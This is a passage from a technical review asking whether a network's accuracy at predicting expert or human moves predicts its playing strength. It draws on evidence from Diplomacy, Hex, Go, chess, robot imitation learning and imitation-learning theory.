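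If every mistake were equally harmful, L would be proportional to the error rate, and the most accurate classifier would be the best choice. When some mistakes are worse than others, a more accurate network can have a higher L. Suppose one network makes 40 mistakes in 100 positions and each loses 0.01, so L is 0.004. Another makes only 30, but five of them lose 0.20 each and the rest lose 0.01 each, so L is 0.0125, about three times as high.

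The Diplomacy team's accuracy figures, besides being for human moves, give every mistake the same weight.

### What the argument assumes

Choosing the most accurate network makes sense if four assumptions hold:

1. An architecture that predicts people better also predicts the operator better.
2. The operator removes the faults that cost the network games.
3. The difference in accuracy is larger than noise.
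4. The more accurate network is not much slower, and its value estimates are no worse.

Some skill at predicting people should carry over to predicting the operator, because the map, the rules and the form of the orders stay the same, and in the main runs half of the operator's candidates came from the network that imitates people. In 1,000 games that each type of agent played against itself, the agents produced by the loop fought their neighbours more often than the human-imitation network did. But conflict between two players on one turn predicted conflict on the next about equally well in both cases. An encoder that reads recent orders may therefore remain useful, although neighbouring armies could produce the same pattern by staying near each other.

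Other parts of the skill probably do not transfer to predicting the operator's moves. Predicting that an absent player will hold every unit improves accuracy on human games, but the operator never abandons a game. Its choices also depend on which 16 candidates it draws, so no network can predict them perfectly. Comparing the four architectures on the operator's moves would have tested whether the skill transfers, without running the loop to the end.

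The training rules give some reason to think that the operator removes harmful faults in later rounds, despite its poor start. The team ended unfinished games at random, with a 5% chance each year after the second, and rewarded each player with their share of the supply centres. Under this rule, only about 9% of games without a winner would reach year 50. A player who idles while others expand ends with a smaller share, so the value network can learn that idling reduces the reward.

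Noise in the test games is probably too small to explain the difference in accuracy. After cleaning, 1,260 no-press games and 1,838 press games remained for testing. Assuming a network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across games, its average over 1,260 games would have a standard error of about 0.28 points. The uncertainty in the difference should be smaller, because all the networks predicted the same games and tend to be less accurate on the same ones. Differences between training runs are a more serious concern. Even a real half-point advantage may be too small to matter. If it became a half-point advantage in recovery, B would need the 80 rounds in the table.

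The team gave no timings for the architectures. The last change mainly replaced one description of recent play with another, so it may not have slowed the model much, but even a small slowdown matters. In the invented example, B improves about 8% more per round than A, so it loses its advantage if its rounds take more than about 8% longer. During training, the operator evaluates up to 7 × 16 × 2 = 224 positions on every turn, so a slow encoder adds a lot of time. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues made a similar point about search, that a weaker but faster planner with more rounds is better than one that is too slow.

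Value estimates are a bigger gap in the argument. The policy and value function share an encoder, so changing it can affect both, but the Diplomacy team compared only move prediction and winrates. In the bound, value error has weight 2γ, nearly twice that of imitation error. In Hex, adding a value network made the loop significantly stronger than continuing with a policy network alone. Lower value error is also an imperfect guide. Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate policy iteration*, called the idea that more accurate values lead to a better policy reasonable but "by no means self-evident". Still, the Diplomacy team blamed the value network for the operator's poor start, so value accuracy was an obvious second measure for comparing the four architectures.

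## When do accurate predictions still make a weak player?

A network can predict expert moves more accurately than another network and still lose to it. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although one wrong move may lose the game and another may change nothing. Researchers also measure accuracy on positions that experts reached, whereas in a real game the network has to play from positions that its own moves led to.

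### Mistakes with different costs

The regret of a move is the value a player loses by choosing it instead of the best move available. A regret-weighted error is the average regret over the positions the player visits:

E[Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, π(s))]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of playing a in position s, a\* is the best move and π(s) is the move the policy chooses. Like the weighted loss in classification-based policy iteration, this measure penalizes a mistake more when it loses more value.

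In a hypothetical set of 100 positions from many different games, ten are critical, and a wrong move in any of them lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. In the other 90, several moves are equally good, so failing to match the expert does not lower the chance of winning.

| Network | Routine moves matched, of 90 | Critical moves matched, of 10 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
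| A | 58 | 4 | 62% | 60 points |
| B | 52 | 8 | 60% | 20 points |

Network A is more accurate, but it gives up 0.6 points of win probability per position, while B gives up 0.2. Over a game in which each player makes 30 moves, that adds up to roughly 18 points for A and 6 for B. B would still rank higher if routine mistakes also lost a little win probability. A makes 32 of them and B makes 38, so each mistake would have to lose about 6.7 points for the networks to be equal.

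Accuracy and strength also differ because the expert's move is not always the best one. A network that correctly predicts a person's blunder scores higher on accuracy but chooses a worse move. Regret-weighted error avoids this by comparing each choice with the best move, but it requires the value of every move. In Hex, a long search can estimate those values. The Diplomacy team had only its unreliable first value network to estimate them.

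### Two ways to imitate the same search

Anthony, Tian and Barber found a case in Hex where the less accurate network was the stronger one. They trained two networks on the same 100,000 positions to imitate the same tree search. One network learned only which move the search chose, with the usual cross-entropy loss −log π(a\*|s), where a\* is the move the search tried most often. They called this the chosen-action target. The other network learned how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves, with the loss

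L = −Σₐ [n(s, a)/n(s)] log π(a|s),

where n(s, a) is the number of simulations that began with move a, and n(s) is the total. They called this the tree-policy target.

The chosen-action network mispredicted the search's move 47.0% of the time, slightly less often than the tree-policy network, at 47.7%. Yet the tree-policy network was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, an expected score of about 57% in games between them. Both always played their most probable move, so a difference in randomness cannot explain the difference in strength.

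The tree-policy target reflects how serious a mistake is, because a search divides its simulations fairly evenly between moves that look equally good. Suppose a network gives move X a probability of 45% and move Y 50%, but the search chose X. Swapping the two probabilities would correct the mistake. With the chosen-action target, the swap always lowers the loss by log(0.50/0.45), or 0.105. With the tree-policy target, it lowers the loss by 0.105 times the difference between the two moves' shares of the simulations. That is 0.004 if the search gave X 51% and Y 47%, and 0.097 if it gave X 95% and Y 3%. Training therefore concentrates on the positions where the search clearly preferred one move.

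Simulation counts only roughly measure how bad each mistake is, and they also give the network information about every move instead of just one. Some of the 50 Elo may come from that extra information. Anthony, Tian and Barber attributed the gain to cost-sensitivity (accounting for how bad each mistake is) and did not separate the two effects. They also argued that the extra information could help when search and training are repeated, because the next search uses the network's probabilities for all the moves, including those the current search rejected.

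Both Hex networks imitated the search itself, so this problem is separate from whether a network that predicts people well also predicts the operator well. A team choosing by accuracy on the operator's moves would have picked the weaker network, which was more accurate by slightly more than the half point in Diplomacy. But the four Diplomacy architectures all learned to predict the same kind of target, so their accuracies should be easier to compare than those of two networks trained with different losses.

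### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar positions

Cost per mistake is only part of the problem, because a mistake also changes what the network has to do next. Suppose an imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in the positions an expert reaches. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell for this case. The imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

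T²ε.

The bound has one factor of T because the imitator can make its first mistake at any of T steps. It has a second because that mistake may lead to a position unlike any in its training data, and the imitator may then keep making mistakes until the end. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, the highest total cost possible. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be 1.

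That is a worst case, but simple problems come within a small factor of it. One example is a program that writes a sequence of zeros and ones, working out each digit from the one before. A mistake makes every later digit wrong until another mistake cancels it. If the program has a 1% error rate when given the correct previous digit, it gets about 29 of 100 digits wrong on average when it works from its own output. DipNet had a milder form of this problem within a single Diplomacy turn, where it was less accurate when it had to build on its own orders.

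DAgger, in which the expert labels positions that the learner itself reached, reduces this penalty. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, one of the policies it has produced exceeds the expert's cost by at most about

uTε,

plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the positions from all the rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within about three steps, u is about 3, and the earlier example gives 3 instead of 100. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

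DAgger needs an expert who can be asked about any position. Records of human games aren't enough, because they don't show what the players would have done in positions they never faced. An improvement operator can be applied to any position, so a training loop that uses one can give the network good moves to copy in the positions it reaches through its own mistakes.

### When log loss avoids the penalty

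*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) interpreted bounds of this kind as showing that good imitation requires either a simulator or an expert who can answer questions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that conclusion too pessimistic. It showed that an imitator trained only on recorded games can avoid the quadratic penalty if it minimises log loss, the cross-entropy loss that most networks already use.

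Their argument considers a whole game at once. If one adds up the log loss over every move, the total measures how much probability the network gives to the expert's entire sequence of moves. Minimising it therefore limits the chance that the network departs from the expert at any point in the game. Until the first departure, both have reached exactly the same positions, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the network is playing. A departure can cost no more than R, the difference between the best and worst possible total rewards. For an expert who always plays the same move in the same position, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

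8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of expert games and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the game does not appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 games, a reward of 1 for a win and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.014, whether the games last 20 moves or 200.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- One of the available policies must match the expert exactly.
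- The policy must use the same weights at every step, as most neural networks do, because otherwise the number of possible policies grows with the length of the game.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If each step can add up to 1, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound on the imitator's shortfall when the expert's moves vary. This bound mostly shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes about four times as many games. When only the final result counts, the bound still does not grow with the length of the game. When rewards accumulate at every step, the number of games needed can again grow quadratically with length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's normalised shortfall did not grow when they lengthened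 the task.

Human Diplomacy games probably break the first condition. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when no available policy can reproduce the expert's behaviour. One common cause is that the expert remembers more of the past than the network receives as input. They constructed cases where one of the available policies imitates the expert well, but log-loss training picks another whose error grows with the number of steps, T. Changing the loss does not fully solve this, because they proved that any method that adds up a loss for each step incurs a penalty proportional to T in the worst case.

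A Diplomacy player can remember an ally's betrayal from five years earlier in the game, but the DeepMind network received only recent play as input. In that respect, the theory gives a reason to prefer an architecture that fits human play more closely, since it may be able to represent more of that behaviour.

The guarantee gives less support to top-1 accuracy as the measure of fit, because it depends on the probability of whole sequences of moves. Comparing models by log loss over complete games would have been closer to what the theory uses.

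### Tests with robots

Robotics researchers have compared held-out error with performance more directly than board-game researchers, because trials on a real robot are slow. Each takes minutes, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. Held-out error is usually the difference between the network's movements and those in held-out demonstrations, often measured as a mean squared error. The equivalent of winrate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.

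Results before 2025 were mixed. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and found that choosing training settings by proxies for the reward often worked well enough. In robomimic, published the same year, Mandlekar and colleagues studied robots learning from human demonstrations. According to Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), they found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

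In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) tested whether the timing of mistakes matters when their average size stays the same. They added random errors to the movements of a policy trained to put the lid on a box. In one version they spread small errors over the whole task, and in the other they added larger errors only at moments such as aligning the lid. Mean squared error changed by almost the same amount in both, 2.46% and 2.47%. The success rate fell by 4 percentage points with the spread-out errors and by 40 with the concentrated ones.

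*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to build a better measure. An AI agent watches each demonstration and marks the critical moments, such as grasping or inserting an object, and the measure counts only the errors made then. It can stand in for regret-weighted error and is easier to compute, because it doesn't require an estimate of each action's value. Huang and colleagues ranked 27 simulated policies by error and by success, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where +1 means that lower error always went with higher success and −1 means the reverse. The correlation was 0.61 for ordinary squared error and 0.78 when only critical moments counted. Two further adjustments for how the robot carries out its movements raised it to 0.87.

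The reliability of ordinary error depended heavily on how the policies differed:

| What differed between the policies | Number of policies | Rank correlation of ordinary error with success |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 5 | 1.00 |
| Size of the part that produces movements | 5 | 0.70 |
| Architecture | 3 | 0.50 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | −0.90 |

These groups are tiny, so the individual figures are rough. Still, among the three architectures, the one with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 26 points below the best. The one that scored best on the measure restricted to critical moments also had the highest success rate.

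Kim and colleagues also allowed for mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations. Their measure scores each step between 0 and 1, ignoring deviations no larger than those between successful demonstrations in similar situations. It then multiplies each score by all the earlier ones, because after a mistake the rest of the demonstration no longer shows situations the robot would face, and averages these running products. Suppose nine of ten steps score 1 and one scores 0.2. A plain average is 0.92 wherever the bad step falls, but the running products average 0.84 if it is the ninth step and 0.28 if it is the second. In four simulated tasks, using running products instead of a plain average of the same scores raised the rank correlation with success from 0.63 to 0.76. The measure's full advantage depended on tuning several settings for each task.

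Policies with similar held-out loss can behave differently in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared policies that predict a movement in one step with policies that refine it over several steps. The two types did equally well on most of 28 benchmarks, but the multi-step policies did better on some high-precision tasks, even when their held-out loss was no lower. In unfamiliar situations, their movements stayed closer to the kinds that experts make.

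### The arm that would not move

In Cowling's experiment, a robot policy learned a habit similar to the one the Diplomacy network learned from abandoned games. He trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and compared their held-out errors with the results of 930 attempts on a real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position.

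Many demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved the arm. Staying still is the correct prediction during that pause, so a policy that tends to stay still scores well there. The held-out demonstrations don't penalise a policy for staying still forever, because the person always moved eventually. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. Held-out scores became slightly worse, although the two sets came from different video frames and are not strictly comparable.

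At 200 demonstrations, ranking five sets of policies by held-out error nearly reversed their ranking by success, with a correlation of −0.90. This was partly because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of movement than others, and errors grow with time. But two policies scored over the same stretch had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, while one succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other in 73%. In attempts where the arm started moving, they succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. Held-out error reflected how well the policies performed the task after starting, but not how often they started.

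These results come from one task, one type of arm and a room dimmer than the one in the demonstrations. In brighter light, the policy that rarely moved started moving in 16 of 50 attempts, up from 2 of 50 in the dimmer room. Even so, the experiment shows how a network can learn a harmful habit by predicting its data well, and it supports the DeepMind team's explanation of their network's behaviour. Cowling removed the habit by cleaning the data, without any improvement operator.

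Proxies can still be useful for choices other than picking the strongest policy. Cowling considered held-out error in the movements themselves a sound guide to when to stop training. *DataMIL* (2025), a method for choosing which demonstrations a robot should learn from, used a different proxy that needs no trials. In four simulated tasks, it reports only a small drop in success when this proxy guided the choice of data instead of actual trials.

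### What an improvement operator can repair

An operator can repair a large mistake if its candidates include a better move and its value estimates rank that move higher. Large mistakes are in one way the easiest to catch, because an error of 3 points in the value estimates can easily hide a difference of 1 point between two moves but is much less likely to hide a difference of 10. Network A's critical mistakes may therefore matter less in a loop than in ordinary play.

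The chance of drawing the right move depends on the probability A gives it, which A's accuracy doesn't measure. If that probability is 20%, at least one of 16 independent draws will contain the move 97% of the time. If it is 1%, this falls to 15%. The Hex search depends less on the network here because it tries every legal move in the current position at least once.

The policy's mistakes in unfamiliar positions are harder to correct because the operator may also choose badly there until the value network has learned from the loop's own games.

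Value networks have an accuracy problem too, similar to one that Nathan Lambert and colleagues called "objective mismatch" in 2020. They studied model-based reinforcement learning, where a network predicts how the environment will respond to each action and a planner uses those predictions to choose one. Better one-step predictions did not always lead to better control, because training rewards accuracy on all the data while the planner depends on the predictions that decide between its options. In Diplomacy the rules supply the next position exactly, so the team needed no such model. But the team trained the value network to predict results across all positions, while the operator uses it to rank a few candidates in one position. A small error can change the move if it reverses the top two candidates, even though an error that raises every candidate's value equally does no harm.

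The network's architecture also limits the loop. If the network cannot represent a distinction that the operator's moves depend on, it will fail in every round to copy those moves, however good the operator becomes.

The Diplomacy network also learned from the operator's chosen turns, much like the chosen-action target in Hex. But the operator is random, so when two candidate turns are almost equally good, either may come out ahead in a fresh set of samples, and the training data includes both over many similar positions. The average loss then has the same form as the tree-policy loss, with how often the operator chooses each turn in place of each action's share of simulations. However, each position usually supplies only one chosen turn, whereas the Hex search supplied the results of 10,000 simulations, so the network needs many more positions to learn which choices matter.

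## Did better move prediction mean stronger play in Go and chess?

Across many Go and chess networks, those that predicted moves more accurately usually played better when they had learned from the same games and ran at the same speed. But an accurate network could still weaken a search if it was slow, and in one comparison a slightly less accurate design was hundreds of Elo stronger.

### Go networks that imitated people

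In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) trained networks of different sizes to predict moves from games on KGS, an online Go server. Each network then played against GnuGo, a traditional search program, always choosing its most probable move. The last column converts the winrates to Elo.

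| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy (%) | Wins against GnuGo (%) | Elo relative to GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5 | 3.4 | −581 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0 | 61.8 | +84 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2 | 84.4 | +293 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5 | 94.7 | +501 |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2 | 97.2 | +616 |

Up to the 10-layer network, each extra point of accuracy came with about 65 more Elo. The last step looks steeper, at 115 Elo for 0.7 points, but the standard error of that gain is about 70 Elo because both networks won nearly every game. All these gains came from making the network bigger, so a point of accuracy gained another way could add more or less Elo.

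The pattern is weaker between teams. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey's network, with 44.4% accuracy, beat GnuGo in 86% of games, a much higher rate than the 48.0% network in the table. They used a different collection of games, so the two accuracies are not really comparable. They also left out one highly predictive input, how recently each stone was played, because they believed it would hurt the network's play. Maddison and colleagues kept that input and did not test whether it hurt play. Clark and Storkey's belief is consistent with the later Diplomacy result, where a fuller record of recent play raised accuracy and lowered winrate.

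A person and a network can also have similar accuracy but very different strength. One of the researchers, a 6-dan player, predicted about 52% of the moves in a small sample. The best network predicted 55% but won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan search program. Whom the network imitates also affects its strength. Its input included the player's rank, and with the same weights it won 49% of games against a fixed opponent when set to imitate a 1-dan player and 68% when set to imitate a 9-dan player.

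Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, changed what the network had to predict. Their program, Darkforest, learned to predict the next few moves by both players from the current position. For three moves, the loss is

L = −log p₁(m₁|s) − log p₂(m₂|s) − log p₃(m₃|s),

where s is the position, m₁ to m₃ are the next three moves in the recorded game, and each p is a separate output of the network. In play, only the first output chooses a move. Tian and Zhu hoped the extra targets would make the network learn longer plans. Networks trained on two or three moves won 10 to 15 percentage points more games against a weaker setting of Pachi than networks trained on one.

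Darkforest became known for a large gain in strength from a small gain in accuracy. Tian and Zhu reported 57.1% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for Maddison and colleagues. The win rate rose from 11.0% to 72.6% against Pachi at 100,000 simulations per move, and from 12.5% to 89.7% against Fuego, another search program. The gain against Pachi corresponds to about 530 Elo, whereas a 1.9-point gain in accuracy would give about 120 Elo at 65 Elo per point.

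Much of the difference probably comes from other changes. The version that scored 72.6% predicted three moves, learned from a collection that included professional games, and had a more carefully tuned training schedule. The simplest version, trained on KGS games to predict one move at a time, won 27.3% against Pachi, a gain of about 190 Elo. Size also mattered, since a smaller Darkforest with about as many weights as the network of Maddison and colleagues was roughly as strong as theirs.

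### Accuracy inside AlphaGo's search

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui. They plotted winrate against prediction accuracy for policy networks of four widths, saved at different stages of training. Each network guided AlphaGo's full search in games against the version that had played Fan Hui, so the winrate measures how useful the network was to an improvement operator. Small gains in accuracy brought large gains in winrate. The plotted accuracies, between 50% and 59%, are for positions the networks had trained on, and accuracy on held-out positions was about three points lower.

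An appendix table reports the network's strength when playing alone separately from its usefulness in search. The opponent is always the match version's network, shown in the fourth row, which either plays alone or guides the same search. An input plane marks one property of every point on the board, such as whether it holds a black stone.

| Network | Held-out accuracy (%) | Wins alone (%) | Wins guiding search (%) | Time per evaluation (ms) |
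|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 filters, 4 input planes | 47.6 | 25 | 15 | 4.8 |
| 192 filters, 12 planes | 54.7 | 30 | 34 | 4.8 |
| 192 filters, 20 planes | 54.7 | 38 | 40 | 4.8 |
| 192 filters, 48 planes | 55.4 | 50 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 128 filters, 48 planes | 54.6 | 36 | 53 | 2.8 |
| 256 filters, 48 planes | 55.9 | 67 | 55 | 7.1 |
| The same, averaged over 2 views | 56.5 | 67 | 38 | 13.9 |
| The same, averaged over 4 views | 56.9 | 69 | 14 | 27.6 |
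| The same, averaged over 8 views | 57.0 | 69 | 5 | 55.3 |

The first four networks take the same time to run, and their accuracy and winrate rise together. A 0.7-point increase in accuracy, from 54.7% to 55.4%, came with a 10-point increase in winrate in search. Accuracy didn't fully predict winrate, since the networks with 12 and 20 planes were equally accurate but the one with 20 planes won more games.

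The last three rows use the same weights as the 256-filter network but average its predictions over rotated and reflected copies of the board. This raised accuracy by up to 1.1 points and made the network slightly stronger when it played without search. It also made each evaluation up to eight times slower, so the search could examine far fewer positions, and the winrate with search fell from 55% to 5%. The paper's 57.0% accuracy figure for AlphaGo comes from the slowest version, while the network that played Fan Hui had an accuracy of 55.4%.

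Choosing by the network's own winrate would have led to the same mistake, since the slowest version tied for the most wins without search. It would also have underrated the smallest 48-plane network, which won only 36% of games that way but 53% in search, probably because it was fast. Silver and colleagues gave no margins of error, so the differences between 50%, 53% and 55% may be noise.

AlphaGo also had a policy network that started with the human-imitating network's weights and improved through policy-gradient training, much like the comparison in the Diplomacy work. Without search, it beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games, but the imitation network worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose a "diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move.

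The search formula shows why this could matter. Like the Hex search, AlphaGo adds a bonus to each move's average result:

bonus = 5P√N / (1 + n).

Here P is the move's probability, N counts all simulations from the position, and n counts those that began with the move. Suppose the network's favourite move has averaged 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a better move is still untried. If the network gives the favourite 50% and the better move 30%, the search tries the better move after one simulation. If it gives them 95% and 1%, that takes about 140 simulations. (AlphaGo also rescales the probabilities, which this example ignores.)

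The explanation is plausible but untested. Silver and colleagues reported no score for the two policies in search, and their tournament between versions of AlphaGo did not include one guided by the stronger policy. They did find that a value network trained on the stronger policy's games improved AlphaGo more than one based on the human-imitating policy.

This is good evidence that one network can beat another in a match and still be a worse guide for an improvement operator. It is weaker evidence for choosing the more accurate of two imitators, because all four Diplomacy architectures learned from people and may have proposed a similar variety of moves.

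### AlphaGo Zero and the value of a shared network

In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with an improvement loop that started from random play instead of human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. They tested both on professional games. The last column gives the mean squared error in predicting the winner; always guessing 50% would score 0.25.

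| Network | Professional moves predicted (%) | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3 | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0 | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, twice as many blocks | 51.3 | 0.180 |

The self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, although it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. Its value estimates were better, even for games between people. (The main text of the paper describes the human-trained network as the better predictor of results, but the figures in its appendix show the reverse.)

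Accuracy on human moves is therefore a poor way to rank finished players when one of them has found better moves than people play. This comparison doesn't show whether the human-trained network would have been a good starting model. AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, started from human imitation and then used the same loop. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, but Master also used handcrafted inputs, so the starting model may not explain the result.

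An experiment by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues is closer to the Diplomacy team's choice. They trained four architectures on the same two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Each architecture had either separate networks for policy and value or one network with two outputs. It also used either plain convolutional layers or residual blocks, which add each block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Each architecture then guided the same search, with five seconds per move.

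Residual blocks improved move-prediction accuracy and added over 600 Elo in playing strength. Merging the policy and value networks slightly lowered move-prediction accuracy but reduced the value error and added about another 600 Elo. A team choosing by move-prediction accuracy alone would have kept the networks separate and missed the second gain.

Silver and colleagues gave two reasons for the gain. A merged network needs less computation per position, and learning both tasks pushes it towards a representation that works for both. They considered the second reason more important but did not separate the two by testing the architectures with an equal number of simulations. Speed alone probably explains only a small part of the gain, since the last tenfold increase in search in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) added 137 Elo.

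The accuracy figures in this experiment measure how well the networks predicted human professionals' moves, although the networks had learned from AlphaGo Zero's games. The merged network might have predicted the search's moves as well as the separate networks did. The result is therefore clearest as evidence against choosing a model by its accuracy on human moves and ignoring its value estimates, as the Diplomacy team did.

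AlphaGo Zero's training loop used winrate to choose between checkpoints. Each new network played 400 games against the current best one, with both guiding a search of 1,600 simulations per move, and replaced it only after winning more than 55% of the games. A new network exactly as strong as the current best would pass this test about 2% of the time. Measuring winrate with the search attached avoids the mistakes of testing a network alone, but it takes far more computation than checking predictions on recorded games.

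### Which loss to minimise in small games

AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the sum of a policy loss and a value loss. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, tested whether that sum was the best target. They ran a similar loop in Othello, Connect Four and Gobang (a game of getting four stones in a row), on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. The losses were

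- policy loss, which has the same form as the tree-policy loss in Hex;
- value loss: (v − z)², where v is the predicted result and z is the actual one;
- the sum of the two;
- the product of the two.

Wang and colleagues trained eight players with each loss and entered all the final players in a tournament. Training on value loss alone gave the strongest players in 6 × 6 Othello and both sizes of Connect Four. The choice of loss made little difference in 5 × 5 Othello, and policy loss alone was best in Gobang.

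In three of the six settings, the best players came from networks that had never learned to imitate the search. The number of legal moves may explain this. In 5 × 5 Connect Four, a player has at most five legal moves, so 100 simulations can test all of them without much guidance. Gobang begins with 25 or 36, so a good policy reduces the search more. Diplomacy has far more options per turn than these games, so a good policy should matter even more there.

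Changes in loss sometimes failed to match changes in playing strength during training. In 5 × 5 Connect Four, the players' Elo ratings fell even as their losses kept falling. In 6 × 6 Othello with value loss, Elo rose after the loss had levelled off. These results need some caution because the losses were measured on training positions, while the Elo ratings came from games between versions of the same player. In some runs the value loss dropped almost to zero, which suggests that the networks had memorised results. AlphaGo's first attempt at a value network had the same problem, with an error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones.

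### Chess networks in 2026

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a new architecture on moves chosen by a search, the comparison missing from the Diplomacy work. They trained small networks on self-play games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses an AlphaZero-style loop. The networks differed mainly in how they represented relationships between squares. The best network predicted the search's moves 1.9 percentage points more often than the simplest one and was 83 Elo stronger without search, or about 44 Elo per percentage point.

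The same design was also the most accurate when Monroe and colleagues trained networks of similar size on human games. This supports the Diplomacy team's assumption that an architecture that predicts people well will also predict the operator well, although the evidence comes from one design in one game.

The network still had an advantage when used with search, but a smaller one. Without search, a large Chessformer was 278 Elo stronger than Leela's older convolutional network. Inside the full program, it added a little over 100 Elo. These figures come from different tournaments. The new network also needed about 40% less computation per position. Search adds much more strength than either gain. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

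If each percentage point of accuracy added 44 to 65 Elo, the chosen Diplomacy network's half-point lead would add 20 to 30 Elo in a two-player game, for an expected score of 53% to 55%. The gain per point could be quite different in Diplomacy.

Fixed tests can rank players well when the players differ a lot in strength. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between models' scores on a Go benchmark, KataGo-Bench-1K, and their Elo ratings in games against each other. This correlation is weaker evidence that a test can rank two models of similar strength. In the chess comparison by Monroe and colleagues, a network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) solved more puzzles than Chessformer (94.2% versus 93.5%) but had a lower rating (2,299 versus 2,374).

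When a model trains on the kind of position used to test it, its accuracy can rise while its play gets weaker. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with the large Chessformer network and trained several versions to play better without search. The version trained only on puzzle solutions improved its accuracy on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but it lost 258 Elo and scored only 22% against the original network. Among the versions trained by self-play, the one that solved puzzles best gained a percentage point of accuracy but did not become measurably stronger.

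Miłosz and colleagues blamed the difference between puzzle positions and the positions the network reaches in its own games. A chess puzzle usually has a forced win, so a network trained only on puzzles may learn to play for wins that don't exist in ordinary positions. Predicting every move of ordinary games, as the Diplomacy networks did, is a much broader test.

Their results also show how much a winrate can depend on how a network chooses its moves. When the original network sampled moves from its probabilities, making the sampling less random in positions where the likely result was clear raised its rating by 361 Elo. This changed neither the weights nor the most probable moves, so top-1 accuracy stayed the same.

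Many wrong predictions are harmless when a network will guide a search. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, and in all but 3% it was among the top five. The Go network of Maddison and colleagues predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, but that move was among its ten most probable 94% of the time. A search that examines those ten moves has a chance to correct most of the network's mistakes.

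## When is predicting human moves the goal itself?

A program that stands in for a human opponent has to make the moves a person would make, so its accuracy at predicting human moves measures how well it does this. A program that plays among people also needs to predict them well, because in many games the best move depends on what the other players are about to do.

### The Maia chess models

The best-known models of human chess are the Maia models. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes the original version as nine networks, each trained on players of a different strength, with ratings from 1100 to 1900. Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Researchers can then change the rating while keeping the position and weights fixed, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) does, to compare predictions for weak and strong players. Models like these can act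 as sparring partners, show learners what someone at their level would play, and help catch cheats whose moves are too good.

Monroe and colleagues built the latest version, Maia-3, with their Chessformer architecture. They tested it on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, excluding easily memorised opening moves and positions after either player had run short of time. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous best model, Allie, reached 55.9%, but it used search and had more than four times as many weights.

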